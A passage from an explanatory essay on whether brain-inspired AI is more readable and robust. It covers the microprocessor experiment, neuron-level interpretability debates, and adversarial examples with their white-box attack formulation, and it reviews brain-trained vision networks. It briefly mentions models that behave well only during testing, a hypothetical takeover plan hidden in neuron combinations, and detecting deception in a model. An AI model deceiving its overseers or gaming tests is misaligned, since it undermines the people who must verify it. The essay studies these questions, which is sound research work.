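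A brain-inspired system had looked like a strong competitor on these puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network with 27 million weights, compared with billions in a language model, that learned from about 1,000 examples per task. The network did well on ARC, difficult Sudoku puzzles and finding paths through large mazes. The paper attributes these results to a hierarchy modelled on the brain, whose parts work at different speeds, and presents them as a challenge to the non-hierarchical designs that most of the field prefers.

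The scores alone can't show that the hierarchy was responsible, because the network was also *recurrent*, meaning that it repeatedly fed its own results back into itself. With a Sudoku, for example, one pass might fill in a few squares and the next could use them to fill in more. Researchers can separate the two features with an *ablation*, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and measure what changes. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, carried one out on this network. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), the later analyses suggest that most of the gain may have come from recurrence rather than hierarchy. The paper adds that the Tiny Recursive Model, which applies a single small network repeatedly, matches or beats more complicated hierarchical designs.

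Other successful systems support the same conclusion. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) names the *refinement loop* as the central theme of the year's progress. This loop gradually improves a program or model using feedback on each version. The combination of three language models also used a refinement loop. It wrote candidate programs, tested them by running them, and had other models judge the results.

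A supporter of brain-inspired design could fairly answer that the brain is also recurrent, so the Hierarchical Reasoning Model may still owe its success to something brains do. Rao and colleagues contrast the cortex's recurrent networks with transformers, which reread a long stretch of input. But nobody needs neuroscience to think of recurrence, since people also revise drafts and engineers repeat calculations until the answer stops changing. The part of the model that came specifically from the brain's organization seems to have mattered less.

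The episode also shows that a small model does not have to be readable. An engineer who opened this one would find 27 million weights and no list of Sudoku rules. Brain-inspired structure made Vicarious' models readable because it gave them parts that stood for objects, rules or places, which a hierarchy of ordinary networks does not have.

### From one room to a city

George's readable models have so far dealt with letters, a simple video game and simulated rooms. Later comparisons were on a similar scale. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* tested a rival model against cognitive graphs in buildings of 7 to 23 rooms. These tasks cover far less than the work people do, or even what language models already do. They therefore provide little direct support for the feasibility claim, although the Vicarious models did learn quickly and adapt well within their small settings.

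Size is a problem for readers too. An inspector who spends one minute on each node can check a map of 48 locations in less than an hour. A map with a million nodes would take

1,000,000 / (60 × 2,000) ≈ 8.3 years

at 2,000 working hours a year, and the model would probably have changed by then.

Grouping the nodes of the cognitive graph is a partial answer. In one experiment, the model learned a building with 16 rooms, and a standard algorithm then sorted the graph's nodes into closely connected groups. Some rooms were split into two or three groups, but no group contained nodes from more than one room. Sorting the groups again produced the building's four main areas. An inspector could start with these four areas and look at individual squares only where something seemed wrong. This worked because the building had four areas joined by narrow passages. It is less clear what would correspond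 to a room in a map of office politics.

Larger maps can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. In an empty room, the model could tell squares apart only near the walls. It still learned the layout of a 6-by-8 room perfectly, but in a 9-by-11 room it confused a few squares in the middle. A map that merges two squares into one node makes the room look simpler than it is. If one of those squares had a hole in the floor, someone inspecting the map would have no reason to suspect it.

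The most serious difficulty is deciding which camera images show the same thing, which a household robot must do before it can build a map. The cognitive graph avoided this problem because it received a ready-made colour at every step, and the Schema Network avoided it because it received a list of entities. George and colleagues suggest sorting the images into clusters and building the map from those. If a large neural network does the sorting, the map may stay readable while its labels become unreliable. A cluster that engineers call "mat" might also contain a few images of a sleeping cat, and an inspector might then approve a route that runs over the cat. The Recursive Cortical Network, which can show the pixels behind each decision, was an attempt to make this stage readable too, but it read letters, and a kitchen contains far more kinds of object than an alphabet does.

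George's group at Google DeepMind tried to connect its maps to transformers, the leading type of network. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) extracts maps from a transformer's internal representations. This could combine a transformer's ability to learn with a map that people can read. Such a map would be useful for safety only if the system planned with it. Engineers could check this by closing a door on the map and seeing whether the system takes another route.

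## The microprocessor experiment: how readable is a brain?

People can read George's small maps because each node stands for a place. A brain may have no such parts, or nobody may know how to pick them out. If neuroscientists can't read brains, making a program more like a brain won't by itself make it easier to read. It is hard to judge how well neuroscientists read brains, because nobody has the correct explanation of a brain to compare theirs with. Jonas and Kording (2017) got around this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand.

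### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

The device was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. That team also built a simulator that shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal. They counted a transistor switching on as a neuron firing, and the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three kinds of behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games for long, so they mostly studied the chip while it was starting them up.

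An electrical engineering student can explain how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. One instruction might add the numbers in two *registers*, small stores that hold one number each. The part that does the addition is made of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each containing a few transistors. The explanation hardly mentions individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would produce a similar explanation.

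### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 cases all three games failed. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

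Each transistor on the chip helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that any program might need. None specializes in a game, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might decide that some of those 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

A simplified adder shows how the mistake arises. It adds two binary digits and gives a two-digit answer, in which 10 means two and 11 means three. Suppose damage to one transistor leaves the left-hand digit stuck at the same value in every answer. Suppose also that, while starting up, Space Invaders needs only the sum 1 + 1 and Donkey Kong needs only 1 + 0.

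| Sum | Correct answer | Left digit stuck at 1 | Left digit stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 (Space Invaders) | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 1 + 0 (Donkey Kong) | 01 | 11 | 01 |

Only Donkey Kong fails when the digit is stuck at 1, and only Space Invaders fails when it is stuck at 0, so the same part of the adder would be labelled a "Donkey Kong" part or a "Space Invaders" part depending on how it was broken. The experiment correctly shows that a game needs the part to work, but gives no indication that the part does addition.

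Jonas and Kording think the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation while they damaged it. Isolating one operation is harder still in animals, since even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement at once. A brain can also reorganize after an injury, so that other regions take over the functions of the damaged one.

### Six more ways to miss an adder

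They tried six other standard analyses, with similar results.

| Method | What it found | What it got wrong or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", one of which stores information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Matching each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong matches | The matching transistors they examined don't directly control brightness |
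| Correlating transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs, strong patterns in larger groups | The simple interactions that produce the patterns |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some true influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and linked two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong |
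| Summarizing all the activity with six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses either one |

Three transistors are enough to produce this odd-looking correlation result. Two are each on half the time, independently of each other, and the third is on when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three look unrelated. If all three were independent, they would all be on at once an eighth of the time, but they never are. Someone who checked only pairs would miss this strong pattern.

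The prediction method is known as *Granger causality*, and by its standard the barometer would count as a cause of storms.

The last method came closest to success, recovering signals that matter to the chip's operation. But Jonas and Kording recognized them by comparing the six summaries with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and no such list exists for a brain.

### Is the chip a fair test?

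One objection to the experiment is that brains differ from microprocessors in important ways. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas the brain evolved. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and many neurons work at once. Brain regions may also be more specialized than regions of this chip, in which case it would make more sense to ask what a neuron responds to. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be sceptical about generalizing between the two.

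They reply that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip behaves identically every time, and the experimenters could record or alter anything they liked. Methods that struggle under these conditions seem unlikely to work better on a brain, which is larger and noisier and can only be partly observed.

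A stronger objection is that the analyses mostly searched for patterns, without a theory of what the chip might be doing. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them, and Jonas and Kording say that knowing this would have helped. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using. Their verdict is also a judgement, since they had no scale for measuring understanding. The experiment does establish that these methods can produce plausible results, some strikingly like results from real brains, without explaining how the system works.

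### Complete wiring diagrams

Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip because they had its wiring diagram and knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. A complete map of an animal's neural connections, or *connectome*, might similarly help researchers simulate its nervous system, but it doesn't show exactly how neurons respond to their inputs.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his co-workers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as the map predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to.

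Research on the adult fruit fly gives the optimists more support. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of one fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and his co-workers turned the map into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rule for firing. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in starting to feed. Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, used machine learning to find the unknown connection strengths in the fly's motion-detecting system, based on its wiring and the assumption that its job was to detect motion. The resulting predictions agreed with 26 earlier studies of the fly's neurons.

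These successes go further than one would expect from Jonas and Kording's chip experiment, but they concern feeding, grooming and motion detection, where researchers already had a good idea of what the circuit was for. Nobody has a comparable understanding of the circuits behind a decision to lie. The human brain also has around 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and no one has mapped it in the same detail.

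### Reading a language model's neurons

An engineer studying an artificial network can record every value, change one of them and run the network again on exactly the same input. If the household robot threw away the birthday cake, the engineer could replay the decision a thousand times, switching off a different neuron each time. A neuroscientist can't return an animal to the exact state it was in a moment ago. But Jonas and Kording had similar access to the microprocessor. Researchers can use such access to test an explanation, but they still have to come up with the explanation themselves.

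For years, many researchers thought that individual neurons in these networks were the wrong place to look. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was *superposition*, in which a network short of neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. Two neurons could represent three concepts this way:

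cat = (1, 0), car = (0, 1), sock = (1, 1)

The first neuron fires for cats and socks, which have nothing in common. The code works as long as cats and cars rarely appear together, because the two together would look like a sock.

To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent the activity with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. But sparse autoencoders can find units that look meaningful even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. This resembles the problem Jonas and Kording found in their microprocessor experiment.

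Interpreting a language model may not require a sparse autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as those of a sparse autoencoder. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, had helped to popularize the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

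Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start responding to additional, related features during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. He also reports that after some changes to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those changes to help deep networks learn, not to make them easier to interpret or more like brains.

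In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the figure was about 90% in a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model. That study counted neuron "poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

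Chance in the sample isn't much of a worry, since for 70% of 500 the margin of error is only about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04

The definition is a bigger problem. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable. The 2023 project, described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and then scored how well it accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Having "one main job" is an easier standard to meet. An inspector who learned that a neuron detects "iy" would be surprised to see it fire at "do it yourself", even though Cammarata would count the neuron as a success.

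Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still mix concepts. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries about what neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects, he suggests, could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has

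307,200 × 307,199 / 2 ≈ 47 billion

pairs of neurons, before anyone considers larger groups. Cammarata can answer that each neuron a researcher understands limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as it goes on. That is plausible, but a crossword has a solution that someone can check.

Others are more dismissive. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper with more of the evidence. Until that paper appears, his percentages are best taken as a reason to look at neurons again. If they are even roughly right, brain-inspired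 designs will have to be more readable than their advocates assumed in order to have any advantage in transparency.

### Does reading a model make it safer?

In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the mechanisms inside networks, to find out whether it makes models safer. Bengio is one of the paper's senior advisers. The case for mechanistic interpretability is that tests of behaviour can miss a model that behaves well only during testing. Researchers who understand the mechanism might edit what a model knows, steer it as it runs, or monitor it for signs of trouble.

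But Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current methods are suitable for the failures that behavioural tests miss, which matter most here. Partial understanding can also create false confidence. An overseer who had labelled 90% of a model's neurons might stop looking, even though the problem could be in the remaining 10%. Steven Byrnes also objects to relying on interpretability, and his objections apply to brain-like systems too.

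The survey also warns against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network. The chip's transistors carried information about the screen's brightness without helping to set it. Similarly, detecting an active concept of deception in a language model wouldn't by itself show whether the model was planning to deceive someone or reading a detective story. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the model behaved differently.

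### Comparing two programs

A supporter of brain-inspired AI can object that most of this compares the wrong things. A brain-inspired system would be a program rather than living tissue, and engineers could record, alter and rerun it as easily as a language model. On this view, the difficulty of reading real brains would not count against such a system.

This is a good reply, and it removes the disadvantage of access. But it also means we can't presume that brain-like designs are easier to read, because that now depends on a program's parts. George's cognitive graphs do well here, while a program built by copying the brain's tangle of connections, without understanding what they do, would do badly. Language models also have an advantage, because researchers have spent years building tools to interpret them. Barez and colleagues list it as an open problem whether these tools will work on designs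 other than the transformer.

Engineers could test how readable particular systems are by starting from a known answer, as Jonas and Kording did. For example, they could take two programs that control a kitchen robot equally well and give both the same hidden fault, such as ignoring children who wear green. Inspectors who didn't know about the fault would then try to find and repair it using only the programs' internals. The time they took would measure transparency better than whether a diagram of the system looks sensible.

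### Would local computation help?

One general reason to expect a brain-like program to be easier to read is that the brain has to do much of its work locally, because its signals travel slowly and each connection carries little information. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that computers with similar limits would produce more interpretable AI. Today's graphics chips exchange huge amounts of data quickly, which makes it practical to train networks in which almost everything influences everything else.

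Their argument starts from simple statistical models. In an *additive model*, each input makes a separate contribution to the result:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If a bank scored loan applications this way, an applicant could see how much income had added to the score and how much debt had subtracted. But the effect of debt may depend on income, and the model would then need a term for the two together. With ten inputs there are 45 possible pairs, and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. Each extra term can make the model more accurate but harder to read. A decision tree, which tests one input at a time, is easy to follow for much the same reason as an additive model. Improved versions of such trees often outperform neural networks on data that comes in tables, but neural networks do much better on images and language.

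Seet and colleagues reason by analogy that hardware with slower connections would encourage this kind of separation, because each unit would have to do more of the work by itself to keep up. They report no experiment of their own. The closest evidence they cite is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, a method that penalizes long connections as a network learns. It made networks more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance, though the tasks were small.

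But complexity can move from the connections into the units. Seet and colleagues concede that biological networks are hard to interpret, but they attribute this to neurons computing functions that differ from those used in human mathematics, rather than to the networks being local. They may be right, but knowing that a unit has few connections doesn't help an inspector much if nobody can describe what the unit does. They suggest penalizing complicated interactions during training, which would limit the problem but might reduce capability.

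They also point out that doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating a particular part of the brain. This is evidence that localised systems are easier to control, which they distinguish from being easier to understand. Developers can already do something similar with a language model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, often without knowing in detail how the model uses that pattern.

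The 6502 is a good test of the localisation argument because its functions are highly localised. The decoder, the registers and the arithmetic unit each occupy a known area of the silicon. Jonas and Kording took the recordings for their Granger analysis from areas that matched these circuits, but the method still got some of the influences wrong. Engineers can read the chip because they know what an adder is, and having each adder in one place helps them a great deal.

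## Vision networks trained to resemble brains and human judgement

A network might behave sensibly even if nobody can interpret it, and some researchers expect that making networks more like brains will make this more likely. Vision is a good place to test the idea because engineers can take an ordinary image-recognition network, make one copy more like an animal's visual system, and show both copies the same difficult pictures.

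### How a dog becomes a microwave

*Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by one of the researchers behind *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describes a photograph of a pet dog, Marvin. A network correctly labels him a chihuahua. After someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the network confidently labels him a microwave. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly to cause a mistake.

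Such a small change can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 of them. For small changes, a network's scores behave roughly like a weighted sum of these numbers. Suppose "chihuahua" leads "microwave" by 5 points, and that moving any one number from its minimum to its maximum would change the lead by 0.01 points. An attacker who moves every number by one brightness step out of 255, always in the harmful direction, changes the lead by

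150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

and Marvin becomes a microwave. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the lead would typically change by only about 0.015.

More generally, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the network's error L as large as possible, without altering any number by more than a small limit ε:

max L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

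Here x is the picture and y is its correct label. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to find the harmful directions by backpropagation, the same calculation used to train the network. A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of pictures it classifies correctly under attack, and its *clean accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly when the pictures are unaltered.

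People hardly notice these changes, so the network must be relying on something in the picture that people don't use. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network while it learns and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. This takes a lot of computing power and tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, but it needs no neuroscience. Any brain-inspired defence has to be compared with it.

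### Measuring likeness to a brain

Researchers can measure how closely a network resembles a brain by showing the same pictures to an animal and the network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's activity, then check how well the sum predicts the neuron's response to new pictures. They can also test whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network, or whether the network makes the same mistakes as people. Brain-Score, a widely used library, has 106 benchmarks covering neural responses, behaviour and ordinary engineering tests.

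Models can predict brain responses to ordinary photographs well but lack the brain's stability when the images change. When test images differ from earlier ones in contrast, hue or saturation, predictions of macaque neurons' responses may keep as little as 20% of their accuracy. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* found that all the models it tested predicted the responses of high-level visual regions well, but that a change of 3 brightness steps out of 255, invisible to people, often altered the predictions dramatically.

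### Mice on a treadmill

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used recordings from mouse neurons to train a network. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale pictures for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time while the animals sat or ran on a treadmill. A mouse's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same picture, so the team trained a separate small network to predict the responses and used its steadier predictions in place of most of the raw recordings.

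For every pair of pictures, the team then calculated how similar the predicted responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Next they trained an image classifier to do two things at once:

total loss = classification loss + α × similarity loss

The similarity loss penalizes the classifier when its internal responses to two pictures are more or less alike than the mouse's. For example, if the mouse's similarity for a hedge and a lawn is 0.6 and the classifier's is 0.2, the penalty is 0.24. Raising the classifier's similarity to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.02. The weight α sets how much matching the mouse matters compared with getting labels right.

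Both networks sorted small greyscale photographs into ten categories. When the team added heavy random noise, the ordinary network got about 20% right and the mouse-trained one about 50%. The team also used white-box attacks to measure the smallest change to an image that would fool each network.

| Training | Median change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| Towards the similarities in another image network | 0.0028 |
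| Towards shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| Towards the mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The most informative comparison is with the shuffled version, which gave each pair of pictures a similarity that belonged to some other pair, so it contained no information from the mice about those pictures. It still produced roughly half of the improvement. The rest is evidence that the mouse data helped, but adversarial training made the network more than eight times as hard to fool as the mouse data did. Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training works much less well against kinds of attack that weren't used in the training, while their method wasn't designed for any particular attack.

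They also say it is unclear which aspect of the mouse's responses helped. Training directly on the noisy recordings didn't give the same improvement, so the method depended on a good artificial model of the mouse as well as on the recordings.

Other studies found similar results with monkey and human brains. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), a network became more robust when it also learned to predict activity in a monkey's visual cortex. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports those gains from training with human brain waves.

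### A model of the visual cortex at the front

Engineers can also build a simulation of part of the visual system into a network. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues began by comparing 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the macaque's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses also tended to withstand weak adversarial attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85.

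To test whether likeness to V1 causes robustness, rather than just correlating with it, the team built VOneNets by replacing the first stage of several standard networks with a fixed model of V1. Its filters respond to edges of various sizes and orientations, in proportions taken from recordings of monkeys. The model imitates two types of V1 cell, simple and complex, and adds random noise because real neurons are noisy. The rest of the network learns as usual.

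They compared one VOneNet with the standard network it came from and with two specially trained networks. The figures are the percentages of pictures each network labelled correctly. The corruptions are everyday problems such as blur, snow and noise.

| Network | Clean pictures | White-box attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
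| Training on noisy and restyled pictures | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The VOneNet withstood attacks nearly as well as an adversarially trained network and lost far less accuracy on clean pictures. This is the best result for brain-inspired design in these experiments, although the VOneNet improved performance on corrupted pictures by only 1.2 points. The attacks were also weak. Those that altered every pixel changed each value by at most 1/255 of its range, while adversarial training had prepared its network for changes of up to 4/255.

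In an ablation, removing the noise eliminated 30.6 of the 34.7 points the VOneNet had gained against attacks. However, adding noise to a standard network brought less than half of the full improvement in robustness. Drawing the filters evenly from the possible range, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, made almost no difference. A VOneNet without noise predicted V1 responses about as well as one with it, but was far easier to attack. Similarity to V1, at least as the team measured it, therefore can't fully explain the robustness.

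Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is by hiding the harmful directions from an attacker's calculation without removing them. This is called *gradient masking*. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to leave seven VOneNets out of a larger comparison because the networks wouldn't run under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The researchers suspect that earlier results overestimated the design's robustness.

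Dapello and colleagues anticipated this objection. They averaged ten estimates of the harmful direction at every step of an attack, and confirmed that a strong enough attack reduced accuracy to zero. When they switched the noise off during the attack, the network kept more than half of its gain, so training with noise seems to have made the later layers more robust. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but showing that the network withstands AutoAttack would be more convincing.

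Later papers have continued work on the design. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the front end has to resemble V1 to make the network more robust. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex.

### Six macaques

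V1 deals mostly with edges and textures, while the inferior temporal cortex, much later in the visual system, deals with whole objects. Activity there predicts very accurately which objects a monkey or a person will recognise. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from this area in six macaques. They trained networks to make their late stages more like the recordings while still recognising objects, then tested the similarity on animals whose recordings they hadn't used in training.

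The networks that came to resemble macaque brains most closely were also harder to attack, and their mistakes on individual pictures were more like people's. Both improvements carried over to pictures in a different style.

Neither carried over to kinds of object that were missing from the recordings. If the monkeys had seen dogs and cars but no prams, a household robot using such a network would be no better than before at recognising a pram. This is a serious limit because the claim about understanding concerns new situations. The team calls for larger sets of recordings, but covering the contents of an ordinary house would take a great many sessions with monkeys.

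### Robustness without agreement

Robustness and agreement with people need separate tests. For example, a network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, because no attack can change its answer, but it agrees with people only on pictures of dogs.

The most direct way to get agreement is to train on human judgements instead of neurons. Lukas Muttenthaler led a project of this kind, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). People see similarities at several levels. Two poodles are alike as poodles, while a poodle and a lion are alike only as animals. One common way to collect such judgements is to show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. If a network gives each pair a similarity s, its probability of choosing the truck from a dog, a lion and a truck can be

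P(truck) = e^s(dog, lion) / (e^s(dog, lion) + e^s(dog, truck) + e^s(lion, truck))

When all three similarities are 1, the network chooses at random, and P, the probability that it chooses the truck, is 0.33. Raising the similarity of the dog and the lion to 3 raises P to 0.79. If 79% of people choose the truck, training can stop there, and the network will have learned how much people disagree as well as which answer most of them choose. A network trained on such choices ought to do well on more of them, so pictures designed to expose disagreements are a harder test.

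Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 such pictures to test adversarially trained networks. They compared four of the most robust classifiers in pairs. For each picture, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

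Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to split it from another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The first result sounds worse than it is. Whenever two classifiers give opposite answers and a person has to pick one of them, exactly one classifier agrees with the person:

agreement of one + agreement of the other = 100%

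The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, no matter how human-like they were as a group. But the result shows that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

Seventeen other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures provide a better measure. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers covered a little over half the distance from guessing to human agreement. They would presumably do better on everyday photographs, because these pictures came from a search for weaknesses in similar networks.

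Adversarial training brings networks somewhat closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with small, simple pictures, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network disagreed. But a large gap in robustness remains. The best of the four classifiers labelled 79.7% of clean pictures correctly, but only 62.3% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would barely notice.

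*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) proposes that a robust network should withstand strong attacks, and that the attacks that do succeed should alter the features people use to recognise the object. To make the network classify Marvin as a microwave, an attacker would then have to change Marvin's face and ears, which a person would probably notice.

### Do better networks become more like brains?

For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the brain's responses better, so it seemed that engineers might arrive at brain-like vision just by improving accuracy. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that this trend has reversed for the inferior temporal cortex. Other researchers have found that more accurate networks agree with people more often and make mistakes more similar to theirs. Evidently, a network's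 behaviour can become more human while its internal processing becomes less like that of a primate's brain.

The link between likeness and robustness also looks weaker in a larger sample. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 networks on all of Brain-Score's benchmarks. Average likeness to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, whereas the correlation of 0.85 that Dapello and colleagues found among their 30 networks corresponds to 72% of the variation. Likeness to human behaviour explained about 7% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness under stronger ones.

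The two results are compatible, because the larger comparison averages many different measures. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness well, including one based on V1's responses to textures, which is the kind of data Dapello and colleagues used. Another good predictor was whether a network classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict, as in an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. An engineer who wants a robust network might therefore learn more from a test of shape preference than from an overall score for similarity to the brain.

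Making a network robust doesn't reliably make it brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer than other networks to the later visual areas of macaques, although they had become much less like those other networks. Adversarially trained networks had been among the best at predicting V1, so the result may depend on which part of the brain researchers choose and how they measure similarity.

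Primate vision may also owe its stability more to how the brain combines neurons' responses than to the stability of individual neurons. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) measured how much tiny changes to a picture could disturb sites in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex. The paper questions the belief that primate vision sets the standard for robustness. If it is right, copying the responses of individual neurons more exactly may not bring a network much closer to human performance.

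### The NeuroAI for AI Safety plan

Mineault and colleagues want neuroscience to contribute to much more than vision. Their plan addresses three problems, which their co-author describes in The Transmitter. *Robustness* means coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, such as Marvin's altered photograph. *Specification* means getting a system to do what people intend, and here they hope to learn how brains interpret ambiguous instructions, follow social norms and balance competing rewards. *Verification* means checking that a system works as it should, using methods neuroscientists have developed for studying complex networks.

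The microprocessor experiment is a reason for caution about verification. The vision experiments bear only on robustness, where they give the plan modest support. Brain data and brain-like parts improved some networks more than the control versions did, though adversarial training usually did as well or better against the attacks it was meant for. Dapello and colleagues suggest combining the brain-based methods with adversarial training, which is sensible because the two seem to have different weaknesses.

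Language models have a similar problem. According to Fellous and colleagues, minor changes that wouldn't affect a person still disrupt the models' performance on many cognitive tasks. Larger datasets and more computing power haven't solved the problem of adversarial examples, according to an essay in The Transmitter. But a method based on how mice see small grey photographs may have no equivalent for long conversations, where adding or removing a single word, such as "not", can rightly change the answer.

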